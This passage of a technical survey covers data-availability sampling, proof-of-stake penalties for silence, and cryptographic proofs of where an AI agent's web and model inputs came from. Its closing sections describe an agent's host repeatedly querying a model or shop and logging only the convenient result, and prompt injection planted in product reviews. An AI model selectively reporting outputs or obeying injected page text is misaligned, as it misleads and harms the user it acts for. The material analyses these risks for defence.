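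Al-Bassam and colleagues apply the code in two directions. The producer arranges the data in a square of k by k pieces and extends each row and column to twice its length, which gives 4k² pieces. Anyone can rebuild a row or column from any k of its pieces, and each rebuilt one may help to complete others. Recovery fails only if at least k + 1 rows each lack at least k + 1 pieces. To prevent recovery, the producer must therefore withhold at least (k + 1)² pieces, slightly more than a quarter of the total. With k = 32, that is 1,089 out of 4,096.

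If a quarter of the pieces are missing, each random request has a 3/4 chance of missing the gap. A client that makes s requests therefore detects the problem with probability

1 − (3/4)^s.

Five requests give about 76 percent confidence, 15 give about 98.7 percent and 30 give about 99.98 percent. The number of requests needed for a given level of confidence hardly depends on the size of the block.

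A producer could also fill the extra pieces with junk. Clients would get answers to their requests, but nobody could recover the data. Full nodes can prove that the pieces are junk, because a row that doesn't fit the code contradicts the header. The square layout keeps this proof small, since it requires the pieces of only one row or column. A single long code would require a proof about as large as the original block.

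### Why a failed request convinces nobody else

Suppose a client asks for the piece in row 7, column 20, and gets no answer. It has good reason not to accept the block yet, but a second client can't verify that the request went unanswered, as with any complaint about silence. The second client can ask for the same piece itself, but the producer may have released it by then. If a request succeeds, the client can pass the piece on and anyone can check it against the header, though this proves only that this one piece exists.

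Sampling gives each client a reason to accept or reject a block, but it does not prove that the producer did anything wrong. The producer loses the block if enough clients reject it, and nobody has to establish why the data was missing.

A producer can still deceive a few clients by answering all their requests and ignoring everyone else's. Al-Bassam and colleagues reduce this risk by having clients pass on the pieces they receive, so that full nodes can rebuild the block once enough pieces are shared. In the example with k = 32, any 3,008 different pieces are always enough. Collecting that many takes roughly 5,400 random requests, or about 360 clients making 15 requests each. If the clients also send their requests anonymously and in random order, the producer cannot choose whom to deceive. These guarantees assume a known limit on message delay.

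### Sampling in use

Celestia, a blockchain that Al-Bassam co-founded, has used the two-dimensional scheme since its launch in October 2023. Ethereum introduced a simpler version of sampling, PeerDAS, with its Fusaka upgrade in December 2025.

PeerDAS covers the large packets of data that other transaction systems post to Ethereum. It extends them in one direction only and divides the result into 128 columns, any 64 of which can recover everything. A node must obtain at least 8 columns. To prevent recovery, a producer would have to withhold 65 or more, and a node sampling 8 random columns would detect this with a probability of at least 1 − (1/2)^8, or about 99.6 percent. Ethereum also replaces the fraud proof for junk pieces with a cryptographic commitment that lets a node check each piece against the code directly. A node that can't get its columns doesn't treat the block's data as available.

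## 2017 to 2025: Penalties for absence and the conditions for proving it

A node can refuse a block whose data is missing without finding out who hid the data. Refusing blocks doesn't help when votes are missing, because many blockchains can't accept any block without votes. Designers have therefore tried to fine participants who don't vote, and researchers have worked out when such a fine can be based on proof.

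These blockchains use proof of stake. Their voters, called validators, lock up coins as a deposit, and a validator with a larger deposit, or stake, has more voting power. The voting protocol should provide safety, meaning that correct validators never confirm conflicting histories, and liveness, meaning that valid transactions keep getting confirmed. In Tendermint, the protocol behind the Cosmos blockchains, a block needs votes from more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of the stake can stop the chain by not voting.

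### Fines for contradiction and fines for absence

If a validator signs votes for two different blocks in the same round, its signatures are evidence against it that anyone can check, however slow the network was. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of Tendermint designs, that the chain then destroys part of that validator's stake. If two conflicting blocks each win more than two-thirds of the votes in one round, validators with more than a third of the votes must have signed both.

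A missing vote leaves nothing to check, so Cosmos chains count absences. If a validator's votes appear in too few recent blocks, the software temporarily removes it from the validator set and may take a fraction of its stake, without anyone having to establish why the votes were missing.

The count can be wrong. The votes for one block appear in the next block, whose proposer chooses which ones to include, as long as they add up to more than two-thirds. A validator that voted on time can still look absent if its vote arrived late or the proposer left it out, and no later proposer can add the vote.

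One proposal in the survey tries to expose such omissions with signed receipts. Every validator that receives a vote must sign a reply. If a proposer signs a reply that identifies the vote and then leaves that vote out of its block, the reply contradicts the block. But a dishonest proposer can withhold the reply too, so a group of auxiliary validators compares everyone's lists of replies. If members of a large coalition all refuse to answer the same victims, the lists split into two groups. This requires a known limit on message delay, and everyone has to trust the auxiliary validators.

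### Ethereum's inactivity leak

In 2017, Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith proposed Casper, a voting system that later became part of Ethereum. If more than a third of the validators stop participating, Casper can no longer finalize blocks, which means making them permanent. An "inactivity leak" then gradually reduces the absent validators' stake until the active ones hold a large enough share of the remaining stake to finalize blocks again.

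Suppose validators with 60 coins are voting and validators with 40 coins are absent. The active validators have only 60 percent of the stake, so they cannot finalize blocks. If we ignore other rewards and penalties, the leak has to shrink the absent stake to just under 30 coins before the active validators have more than two-thirds of the total. The chain can then finalize blocks again, and the absent validators have lost a little over a quarter of their deposits.

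The leak does not distinguish between a validator that is sabotaging the chain and one whose data centre has lost power. This makes sense as a way to get the chain moving, since absent stake blocks it whatever the reason, but it is harder to defend as a punishment. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, call the leak a heuristic because it has no formal specification and its guarantees are unclear.

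The leak can also take stake from validators that never stopped voting. *Babylon* (Tas, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which dishonest validators stop communicating with the honest ones and secretly build their own branch of the chain. The honest validators can't vote on blocks they have never seen, so they look absent on the secret branch and lose their stake there. On the public branch, the dishonest validators look absent and lose theirs.

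Later, the attackers publish their branch. Nodes that were online throughout can identify the branch that was already public, but a node that joins afterwards receives two chains, each of which penalizes the other side for absence, and cannot determine which penalties fell on honest validators.

### Why a latecomer cannot identify the culprits

Tas and colleagues turned this example into a theorem about "forensic protocols", which collect the validators' records after a stall and must prove at least one culprit's guilt to any node, including one that joined late. They proved that no proof-of-stake protocol can provide both such a protocol and safety without additional trust assumptions, even in a synchronous network with a fixed set of validators.

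The proof follows the two-worlds pattern, but uses dishonest validators where other proofs use network delays. In an example with 300 validators, the protocol needs more than 200 votes to confirm a transaction, and the validators form two groups of 150, A and B. Each group runs the protocol by itself, as if the other had gone silent. Neither has enough votes to confirm a transaction, so each produces a genuine-looking record of a stall that it blames on the other.

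In one world, A is honest and B imitates honest validators cut off from the rest. In the other world, the roles are reversed. A client that arrives after the deadline receives the same two sets of records in both. If the forensic protocol names a validator in B, it convicts an honest validator in the second world, and if it names one in A, it convicts an honest validator in the first.

The general proof divides the validators into as many equal groups as it needs, only one of which is honest. With many small groups, a verdict would usually be right, because most validators are dishonest. Tas and colleagues show that with n validators, the chance of convicting an honest one is still at least 1/n. They require that chance to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, like the chance of guessing a signing key.

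Known message delays let the honest validators detect the silence, but they still can't prove it to the latecomer.

### A public place to answer

Tas and colleagues propose Bitcoin as the additional source of trust. Bitcoin's participants, called miners, compete to add blocks by doing large amounts of computation. The miners would use the same computations to maintain a separate chain, also called Babylon, where validators can post messages. The order of Babylon's blocks shows roughly when each message became public.

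If a proof-of-stake chain stalls, any node can post evidence of the stall to Babylon. The validators must then post their proposals and votes for the next round there instead of sending them to each other privately. Any validator whose messages don't appear within a fixed number of Babylon blocks loses stake. This grace period protects honest validators whose messages an attacker delays.

This works like the signed deadline in Certificate Transparency, except that the protocol sets the deadline and the validator doesn't have to sign a promise in advance. Babylon keeps the record. Anyone who arrives late can read that record and see that a required vote is missing, so the latecomer no longer has to choose between two groups of witnesses.

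Babylon deals with censorship in a similar way. If validators keep leaving a transaction out of blocks, its sender can post it to Babylon with a complaint. From then on, validators may not propose or vote for blocks that omit it, and after a grace period, validators that break this rule lose stake. Validators can't claim they never received the transaction, because Babylon's miners check that the data behind every posting is available.

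With Babylon added to Tendermint, if a stall lasts long enough, either more than a third of the active validators become punishable or somebody has broken Babylon's security. The guarantee requires a synchronous network, at least one honest node at all times and miners who keep Babylon secure, but it doesn't require most validators to be honest. With a longer grace period, an attacker needs more computing power to escape punishment, but transactions may take longer to be confirmed during an attack.

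Six months later, *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) presented a version that uses Bitcoin without modifying it. At regular intervals, validators post a hash of the latest block and their signatures to Bitcoin. If somebody censors a transaction, the chain falls back on Bitcoin to order its blocks. In a synchronous network, this keeps the chain running as long as fewer than half of the validators are dishonest, up from a third. The chain runs at Bitcoin's slower pace while the attack lasts.

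This version prevents some stalls without needing proof of who would have caused them. It cannot withstand a dishonest majority, however, because the proof-of-stake chain posts only hashes and other short messages to Bitcoin, so the majority could post signed hashes of blocks and withhold the blocks themselves. Tas and colleagues prove that every protocol has this limit unless it posts its full transaction data to the trusted chain, and Bitcoin has no room for that data.

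The timestamps can also shorten the time validators must wait before withdrawing their stake. Chains usually impose this wait so that validators can't take their money out and then sign a false history without risking a fine. On Cosmos chains the wait is typically 21 days. In Tas and colleagues' experiments, Bitcoin checkpoints reduced it to less than five hours, at a cost of under $10,000 a year.

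### A limit on how often the network can be to blame

*Accountable Liveness* uses no outside chain, but assumes that most nodes are honest and that the network works properly more than half the time.

Ordinary liveness only requires that a transaction be confirmed eventually, so a stall of any finite length is consistent with it. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden add a deadline. A violation occurs if too many honest nodes still haven't confirmed a transaction when its deadline passes. With 300 nodes, more than 99 is too many.

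They also define a new kind of network, called x-partially synchronous. They divide time into short periods and call a period good if messages arrive within the known limit Δ throughout. In any sufficiently long window, at most a fraction x of the periods may be bad. The network is synchronous when x = 0 and partially synchronous in the usual sense when x = 1.

Suppose Δ is 2 seconds, a period lasts 4 minutes and the window is 24 hours. The window then has 360 periods, and with x = 0.2 at most 72 of them may be bad. A node may be silent in some periods because the network has cut it off, but if it seems silent in 150, network failures cannot explain all of them.

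Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden find it plausible that the internet meets this condition with Δ in seconds, x in the tens of percentage points and a window of tens of hours. They point out that outages lasting longer than a few hours are very rare. Short, frequent interruptions could be a bigger problem than they suggest, because a single one makes the whole period bad. A network that failed for 2 seconds in every 4-minute period would be down less than 1 percent of the time but would have no good periods.

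The assumption implies that any message gets through within the 24-hour window. The designers could use a synchronous protocol that allows 24 hours for message delivery, and some such protocols stay live even if nearly all nodes are dishonest. But confirming a transaction could then take a day or more even when the network is fast. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden want a protocol that normally confirms transactions within a small multiple of Δ and needs the long window only to find culprits after a stall.

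### When a node owes a vote

Their protocol is a slower version of Tendermint. It proceeds in views, each with a randomly chosen leader, and a view lasts 12Δ. If Δ is 2 seconds, it goes as follows:

| Seconds into the view | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 | The leader proposes a block |
| 8 | Nodes cast a first vote for the block |
| 14 | Nodes cast a second vote if the block won more than two-thirds in the first |
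| 18 | In a good view with enough votes, all honest nodes have confirmed the block |
| 20 | Nodes sign a statement if the transactions pending at the start are now confirmed |
| 24 | The view ends |

The pauses let each node work out what the others must have received. Honest nodes pass on every message they get, so if node P has the leader's proposal by second 6, in a good view every other honest node has it by second 8, when the first vote is due. Their votes must reach P by second 10. If P has no vote from node Q by then, P blames Q, unless P has seen something that could have given Q a legitimate reason to reject the block. Similar tests apply to the second vote and the signed statement.

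In a good view, honest nodes never blame each other. If a good view has an honest leader whose block isn't confirmed, at least a third of the nodes must have withheld a required vote, and every honest node blames them. In a bad view, the blame may be worthless, because an honest node that the network has cut off looks just like a saboteur and everyone else may blame it.

A dishonest leader can spoil a good view by proposing nothing, and nobody is exposed to blame because nobody owes a vote. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore group consecutive views into "super-views" and combine the blame within each. If 120 of 300 nodes are dishonest and a super-view contains ten views, the chance that all ten leaders are dishonest is 0.4^10, or about 0.01 percent. The 4-minute periods in the earlier example are super-views of this length.

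### From blame to proof

Suppose a stall has lasted 100 super-views, 51 of them good, and 149 of the 300 nodes are dishonest. For simplicity, assume every super-view has at least one honest leader. A node is majority-blamed in a super-view if more than half of all nodes blame it there. Honest nodes are in the majority and never blame each other in a good super-view, so no honest node is majority-blamed in one.

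An obvious rule is to convict any node that is majority-blamed in more than half of the super-views. This rule never convicts an honest node, because an honest node can be majority-blamed only in the 49 bad super-views. But it may convict nobody. Only 100 dishonest nodes need to withhold votes at a time, so the dishonest nodes can take turns. The good super-views then produce 51 × 100 = 5,100 instances of majority blame, or about 34 for each dishonest node, while an honest node that the network keeps cutting off could have 49.

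Nobody knows which super-views were good, but any two good ones share at least 51 majority-blamed nodes, because each contains at least 100 such nodes, all from the same 149.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden use this resemblance to discard misleading super-views. They draw a graph with one point for each super-view and connect two points if the super-views have at least n/6 majority-blamed nodes in common, which is 50 in this example. They keep a super-view only if

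- it has at least n/3 majority-blamed nodes, here 100, and
- it has connections to at least half as many super-views as there are in total, here 50.

They then apply the obvious rule to the super-views that remain, convicting every node that is majority-blamed in more than half of them.

The new rule is sound, meaning that it never convicts an honest node. Each of the 51 good super-views is connected to the other 50, so the filter keeps them all and can remove only bad ones. The good super-views therefore remain a majority. An honest node is majority-blamed only in bad super-views, so it cannot be majority-blamed in more than half of those that remain.

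The rule is also complete, meaning that it always convicts somebody after such a stall. A bad super-view that passes the filter has at least 50 connections, but there are only 48 other bad super-views. It must therefore share at least 50 majority-blamed nodes with some good super-view, and all of those are dishonest. In the worst case, all 49 bad super-views stay. The number of times that dishonest nodes are majority-blamed is then at least

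51 × 100 + 49 × 50 = 7,550.

That averages about 50.7 for each of the 149 nodes. At least one dishonest node must therefore be majority-blamed in more than 50 of the 100 super-views, and the rule convicts it.

In this argument, silence becomes evidence when there are more absences than network problems could account for. The guilty nodes can't spread the blame evenly enough for all of them to stay below that limit.

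### How many culprits the rule finds

The general version adjusts the thresholds to the assumptions. Let t be the largest number of dishonest nodes that the system allows for. The thresholds are then:

| Condition | General threshold | With n = 300, t = 120 and x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that must blame a node for it to count as blamed in a super-view | n − t | 180 |
| Blamed nodes that a super-view needs | n/3 | 100 |
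| Blamed nodes that two connected super-views share | 2n/3 − t | 80 |
| Connections that a super-view needs | More than a fraction x of all super-views | More than 20 out of 100 |
| Super-views in which a convicted node is blamed | More than a fraction x of those that remain | More than 20 out of 100 |

In the last column, at least 80 of the 100 super-views are good. Leaving aside the few without an honest leader, the good ones blame dishonest nodes at least 80 × 100 = 8,000 times. Up to 20 bad super-views may also pass the filter, and each blames at least 80 dishonest nodes, which adds 1,600 for a total of 9,600.

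A dishonest node escapes conviction if at most 20 super-views blame it. If k of the 120 dishonest nodes escape, the total blame count is at most 20k + 100(120 − k), since all 100 super-views can blame a convicted node. The count must be at least 9,600, so k is at most 30 and the rule identifies at least 90 culprits.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's formula gives the same result. Their protocol can get arbitrarily close to identifying

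t − ⌊(1 + x)(t − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

dishonest nodes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 300 and t = 120, the results for different networks are:

| Largest share of bad periods, x | Culprits the protocol identifies | Upper bound for protocols of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 94 |
| 1/4 | 87 | 90 |
| 1/3 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 74 | 80 |

Even in a perfect network, no method can guarantee more than 100, because 100 absent nodes are enough to stop the chain and the other 20 can behave exactly like honest ones.

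At x = 1/3, the protocol reaches the upper bound. To see why no method can guarantee more, suppose 80 of the 300 nodes crash for the whole window, and three other groups of 20 take turns being unreachable, each for a third of the time. Then 100 nodes are always missing, and the remaining 200 can't confirm anything because confirmation requires more than 200 votes.

One of the three small groups may be honest and cut off by the network, while the other two are dishonest and only pretending to be cut off. That makes 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 dishonest nodes and a network that is bad a third of the time, both within the limits. The messages would look the same whichever of the three groups was honest, so a method that never convicts an honest node can name only the 80.

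This upper bound applies to Tendermint, HotStuff and other protocols that confirm nothing while a third of the nodes are unreachable. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conjecture that it holds for every protocol that meets their basic requirements.

The number of guaranteed convictions also depends on how many nodes take part in the attack. If the system allows for 120 dishonest nodes but has only 100, the more detailed formula guarantees 95 convictions at x = 0.2. With all 120 it guarantees only 90, because a larger group has more room to take turns.

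### Where proof becomes impossible

Proving who caused a stall is possible if and only if x is below 1/2 and the number of dishonest nodes, f, is below n/2. This assumes that the protocol meets the usual requirements under partial synchrony, including staying safe and live with just under a third of the nodes dishonest. Such a protocol doesn't stall in this way when fewer than a third are dishonest, so with 300 nodes, accountability matters when between 100 and 149 are dishonest.

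The limit on x follows from an example with seven nodes: three in group A, three in group B and a single node, C. Confirmation requires five votes. In the first half of the window, A can communicate only with C, and in the second half, B can communicate only with C. At most four nodes are in contact at any time, so nothing gets confirmed.

C has the same records in two different cases. In the first, B is dishonest and pretended to be offline in the first half, and the network cut A off in the second half. In the second case, the network cut B off in the first half, and A pretended to be offline in the second half. The network was bad for half the time in both cases. Any proof against a member of B in the first case would therefore also convict an honest node in the second. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that this holds for every protocol with the best possible tolerance of faults, whatever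 method it uses to find culprits.

The limit on f comes from a case in which two equal halves each claim the other was silent, as in the Babylon theorem. The 2022 and 2025 results therefore don't contradict each other. Tas and colleagues make no assumption about how many validators are honest, and their proof uses worlds in which at least half are dishonest. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden assume that more than half are honest, an additional trust assumption that the earlier theorem allows for. They explain that both results hold because any method that let an honest minority produce a proof against a dishonest majority would also let dishonest nodes frame honest ones.

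### What the proof depends on

In the full protocol, nodes constantly sign and share records of the messages they have received. After a stall, each node applies the graph rule to everyone's records and signs accusations against the nodes it identifies. If more than half of all nodes accuse the same node, their accusations form a "certificate of guilt".

Anyone, including a latecomer, can check the signatures on this certificate. But the certificate consists of statements that messages didn't arrive, so it proves guilt only if the assumptions about the network and the honest majority held at the time. If the network was bad for 60 percent of the window, a valid-looking certificate could name an honest node. Even when the assumptions hold, there is a small chance of error, because the random choice of leaders may produce too many super-views without an honest leader. This chance shrinks as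 the window gets longer. By contrast, two contradictory votes prove a fault under any network conditions and with any number of dishonest nodes.

The certificate may appear as late as two windows after the deadline, so with a 24-hour window, the certificate for a transaction submitted on Monday morning could arrive on Thursday. The chain may still be stalled then and unable to remove the culprits by itself. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden suggest manual intervention or an existing recovery procedure that assumes messages arrive within the length of the long window.

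The protocol is slower even when nobody attacks. Pauses of Δ would be enough to keep the chain running, but the protocol needs pauses of 2Δ or 3Δ so that nodes can infer what others have received. A block can therefore take up to 9Δ to be confirmed instead of about 4Δ, or 18 seconds instead of 8 if Δ is 2 seconds. Sharing full records also takes a lot of bandwidth, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden leave reducing it to later work.

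In a survey, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi compare such proposals by what they add to Tendermint's original assumptions. Ordinary Tendermint needs to assume only partial synchrony to prove that a validator signed contradictory votes. According to the survey, one design that adds accountability for stalls requires a limit on asynchrony and increases latency. Babylon requires a synchronous network and the security of Bitcoin's mining to provide the same accountability.

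## 2016 to 2026: Proving where an input came from

Counting absences helps when a message never arrives, but not when an external input arrives and only one node sees it. Suppose Dana tells an AI agent to buy a certain printer at the shop's current price, up to $200. The agent opens the shop's web page, pays $194 and logs that the page showed this price. Replay cannot check whether the page showed $194, and the shop's web server, unlike a PeerReview node, doesn't sign what it sends.

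### Why a secure connection is not a receipt

Websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. A session begins with a handshake, in which the server presents its certificate and signs a temporary public key. The server and the client, here the agent, then compute a shared secret and derive the session's keys from it. They use these keys to encrypt every later message and attach an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

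When the agent receives a page with a valid tag, it knows that the shop sent it, since only the two of them have the key and the agent did not write the page itself. An auditor cannot rule out that the agent wrote it, because the agent could have invented a page with any price, computed a valid tag and encrypted the result. The server's signature from the handshake doesn't help, because it doesn't cover the pages that follow.

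Recording the encrypted session and adding a zero-knowledge proof does not solve this, as *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains. Such a proof establishes a statement about some data without revealing the data. The agent could use one to prove that the recording decrypts to a page with a price of $194 and that every tag is valid, but it could give the same proof for a recording it had made up.

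*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes proofs of this kind for an agent's calls to an AI model. The agent records the session and uses the session keys as a secret input to the proof. This step shows where the reply came from only if something else prevents the agent from using those keys to forge the reply.

### Hardware that fetches the page

Town Crier, a system from 2016, fetches web pages inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or change its data. The program opens the TLS session itself, so the session keys stay inside the protected area, and it signs what it receives. The hardware also certifies which program is running, so an auditor can check that the program reports pages faithfully.

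The auditor no longer has to trust the agent or the computer's owner, but must trust the hardware's manufacturer and the protection itself. Researchers have found attacks on such hardware. According to Zhang and colleagues, one broken device could leak the contents of a session, including passwords. Comparing the results of several devices would help catch a false page but wouldn't prevent the leak.

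### Servers that sign their sessions

The shop could also sign what it sends. *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) extends TLS to allow this. The server keeps a running hash of all messages in both directions, along with their order and the session's start time. When the client asks for evidence, the server signs this summary with its certificate's private key. The client combines the signature with its saved messages to produce a proof, and can hide sensitive parts such as passwords.

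The signature has to cover the requests as well as the replies, because many web replies don't identify the request they answer. Ritzdorf and colleagues give the example of a service that answers "$10" when a client asks for the price of a stock. If the signature covered only "$10", the client could present it as the price of a different stock. The signed summary also starts right after the handshake, so the client can't leave out the beginning of the conversation.

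This approach adds the least overhead. In Ritzdorf and colleagues' tests, it added less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for replies of up to 10 kilobytes. The auditor needs to trust only the shop and the usual certificates. But the shop has to install the extension, and a shop that benefits from deniability has little reason to install it. Even with the extension, the shop could send a price and then ignore the agent's request for evidence, leaving the agent with an unsigned page.

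*ROSEN* (2021) also objects that earlier proposals for adding signatures to TLS are not robust enough for uses that require high reliability, and that they force the signing party to provide evidence for everything in a session, even if it wants to vouch for only one document.

### A key in two halves

A third approach leaves the server unchanged and gives the client only part of the key. TLSNotary, an early system of this type, had an outside auditor attest to a client's session, but at first it worked only with TLS 1.1 and earlier, which are now obsolete. Zhang and colleagues built DECO, which works with modern TLS.

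In DECO, the agent and a verifier together play the role of one client. Let G be a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The shop's server picks a secret s and sends S = s·G. The verifier picks a secret v and sends v·G to the agent. The agent picks a secret a, adds a·G and sends the sum to the server, which sees an ordinary client. The server then computes the shared secret

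Z = s·(a·G + v·G) = a·S + v·S.

The agent can compute only a·S, and the verifier only v·S. They derive the session keys through a two-party computation, which uses both values without revealing either party's value to the other. In the simpler version of the protocol, the agent gets the whole encryption key but only one share of the key for the authentication tags, and the verifier gets the other share.

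The session then goes as follows:

1. The agent and the verifier jointly compute the tag for the agent's request, and the agent sends the request to the shop.
2. The shop replies with an encrypted page and its tag. The agent cannot compute a valid tag for a different page, because it lacks the verifier's share of the key.
3. The agent sends the encrypted page and its own share to the verifier, which commits the agent to this page.
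4. The verifier releases its share. The agent can now check the shop's tag. It could also forge new tags, but the verifier already has the page.
5. The agent proves to the verifier what the page contained.

Some TLS sessions use the AES-GCM cipher, in which one key both encrypts and authenticates a message. Someone who knows that key can find a second key that decrypts the same encrypted message to different text and still passes authentication. In these sessions, the agent therefore also has to commit to its share of the key before it learns the verifier's share.

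These steps convince only the verifier. Anyone else has to rely on the verifier's signed statement. If the verifier and the agent collude, together they have the complete key and can forge any page. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several independent verifiers and accepting the majority's answer.

The agent may also want to hide most of the page, for example Dana's address, which allows it to quote out of context. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Bob falsely claims to have more than $1,000 in the bank. He sends customer service a message containing the words "balance: $5000", opens his messages in the same session and reveals only those words, which the bank's server really did send. To prevent this, Bob has to prove that the words come from the field where the bank reports his balance. Without a similar requirement, the agent could do the same with a price mentioned in a product review.

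Zhang and colleagues timed DECO on a bet about a stock price, in which the winner proves that the price passed the agreed target without revealing the stock or the target. The table compares this with the other two approaches:

| System | Whom the auditor must trust, besides the website | Does the website have to change? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town Crier | The hardware and its maker | No | About 0.6 seconds for a similar task |
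| TLS-N | Nobody | Yes | Under 1.5 milliseconds per request, for replies up to 10 kilobytes |
| DECO | The verifier | No | 13.8 seconds on a fast local network, 18.6 seconds between Ohio and Oregon |

The zero-knowledge proof took nearly 13 seconds of DECO's time, so an agent willing to show the whole page could finish much faster. The figures exclude preparation that the two parties can do before the session. That preparation took about 13.5 seconds over the longer distance.

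### Proofs for an agent's model and tools

An AI agent has many such inputs, because it usually sends its questions to a model on another company's servers and gets data from online services. The agent's host, the party that runs its software, can change what goes in and out. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have already impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

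Their remedy starts with a public document that lists the agent's model and tools and a way to verify each one's replies, such as a notary's public key. The hash of this document is the agent's identity, so declaring a different model changes the identity. For each action, the host supplies proofs of the model and tool calls that led to it. A verifier checks each proof and whether the host built the requests and read the replies as the document specifies.

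Grigor and colleagues use a current version of TLSNotary for calls to a model. A notary takes part in the TLS session, as DECO's verifier does, and signs a commitment to the conversation without learning its contents. The host can later reveal parts of the conversation while keeping passwords and private prompts hidden. The proof depends on the security of the notary, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge conversations. Several notaries could share the role, or the notary could run on trusted hardware, which added about 12 percent to the total time in their tests.

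They also tested a proxy on trusted hardware, which fetches replies much as Town Crier does. These are their average times, in seconds, for a short request and reply:

| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

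The notary's overhead grows because each call resends the whole conversation to the model, and longer transcripts take longer to notarize. An agent could limit this by summarizing older messages. The model's size has little effect on the overhead. By contrast, proving cryptographically that a model computed its answer correctly took about 15 seconds even for a neural network with only 61,000 parameters.

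Grigor and colleagues combined the two methods in a trading agent, VeriTrade. It gets market data through the hardware proxy because the data is public, and notarizes its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because they involve secret access keys. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy. That delay matters little to an agent that trades a few times a day.

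Other designs leave the choice of evidence open. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that hire and pay each other, accepts hardware attestations, zero-knowledge proofs or signed execution logs as proof that a service did its work. These differ in strength. If the service signs its own log and nobody else signs the inputs, the buyer still has to trust the service's account of which inputs it received.

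### What a genuine price leaves open

If Dana's agent has a valid proof for the page with the $194 price and the notary was honest, the auditor can be confident that the shop's server sent that page to the agent.

The proof does not show that the price was true. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server in their security model, and Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as specified. If a service reports a false market price, the proof preserves the false number, just as a signed sensor reading preserves the effect of a fan in front of the sensor. Similarly, notarizing a model's reply shows that it came from a company's server, but not which model the company ran.

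Whether the input is true is less of a concern when a shop quotes its own price, because the quote is an offer rather than a report about something else. If the shop shows $194 and then charges $210, the proof is good evidence against the shop. But if the page says that the printer "usually costs $300", the proof shows only that the shop made that claim.

The shop may also have shown other people a different price. A buyer could use DECO to prove that a shop had quoted her more than a certain amount, and Zhang and colleagues built a version that hides her name and address. They present it as a way to report price discrimination, but a single proof concerns only one buyer's price. To show that the shop treated two buyers differently, an investigator would need proofs from both, for the same product at about the same time. Even then, the shop might have changed its price for everyone between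 the two visits.

If the shop and the agent's host collude, the shop can serve a special page for the notarized session. Grigor and colleagues exclude such collusion from their guarantees.

### Asking until the answer is convenient

The agent's host can mislead Dana even if the shop is honest and no page is faked. Suppose the host earns a percentage of every sale, and the shop's price changes during the afternoon. The agent loads the page five times and sees $162, $158, $171, $166 and $194. It buys at $194 and logs only the last page. Every entry in the log is genuine, but Dana would have paid $158 if the agent had bought after loading the page the second time.

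The agent can watch the price over ordinary connections and call in the notary only when the price suits its host, so the notary's session count would not reveal the four earlier visits. The shop could reveal them if it kept a record and was willing to share it.

Model calls make this easier, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model recommends a purchase in 20 percent of runs, a host that asks up to five times has a chance of

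1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent,

of getting at least one recommendation. It can then present that reply with a perfect proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious host can choose which outputs to reveal. Their method authenticates the outputs a verifier sees, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier sees all of them.

The host can also reuse an old proof, such as by presenting Monday's price on Friday. The signed start time in TLS-N would expose this. Grigor and colleagues' system has no such protection yet, and they suggest adding timestamps or values from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. A request that contains Friday's number cannot have been made on Monday. This limits how old a reply can be, but the host can still make five fresh requests and discard four.

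A stricter rule could require the agent to use the first reply it gets after 3 p.m. in a session that the notary opens. In DECO, the verifier already helps fix the form of the request in advance, so the agent cannot choose the question after seeing the answer. Fixing the time too would remove most of the agent's freedom to choose. But the agent could still claim that the connection failed at 3 p.m., and the auditor would again have to interpret a missing message.

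### When the source is a person

Dana's instruction is an external input too. If her phone signs "buy this printer for at most $200", the log can prove that her key approved those words. If the agent then pays $250, the signed payment contradicts the signed limit, which gives Dana evidence of a commission fault. The agent's operator can't claim that she agreed to the higher price.

The signature is much less useful if Dana says that she misunderstood. She may have thought the printer came with ink, or the agent may have shown her a summary that left out the delivery charge. She may have pressed "approve" without reading anything, or somebody else may have been holding her phone. The log would contain the same valid signature in each case. Tying an approval to the exact details of an action makes it clearer what the key was used to approve, but not what Dana thought she was approving.

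*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), requires that any important action an agent takes be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge by that human afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. A signed instruction helps most with tracing the action, and it helps with enforcing the limits if Dana stated them precisely. If she contests the purchase because of a misleading summary, a record of what her screen displayed may matter more than her signature. The operator would probably have to provide that record, since its software produced the summary.

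### When the source is the open web

Web pages can contain text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Somebody might plant such text in a product review, and the agent might then buy something Dana never asked for. This attack, called prompt injection, works partly because agents often mix text from different sources. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted data into one shared model context, the text from which the model produces its next step.

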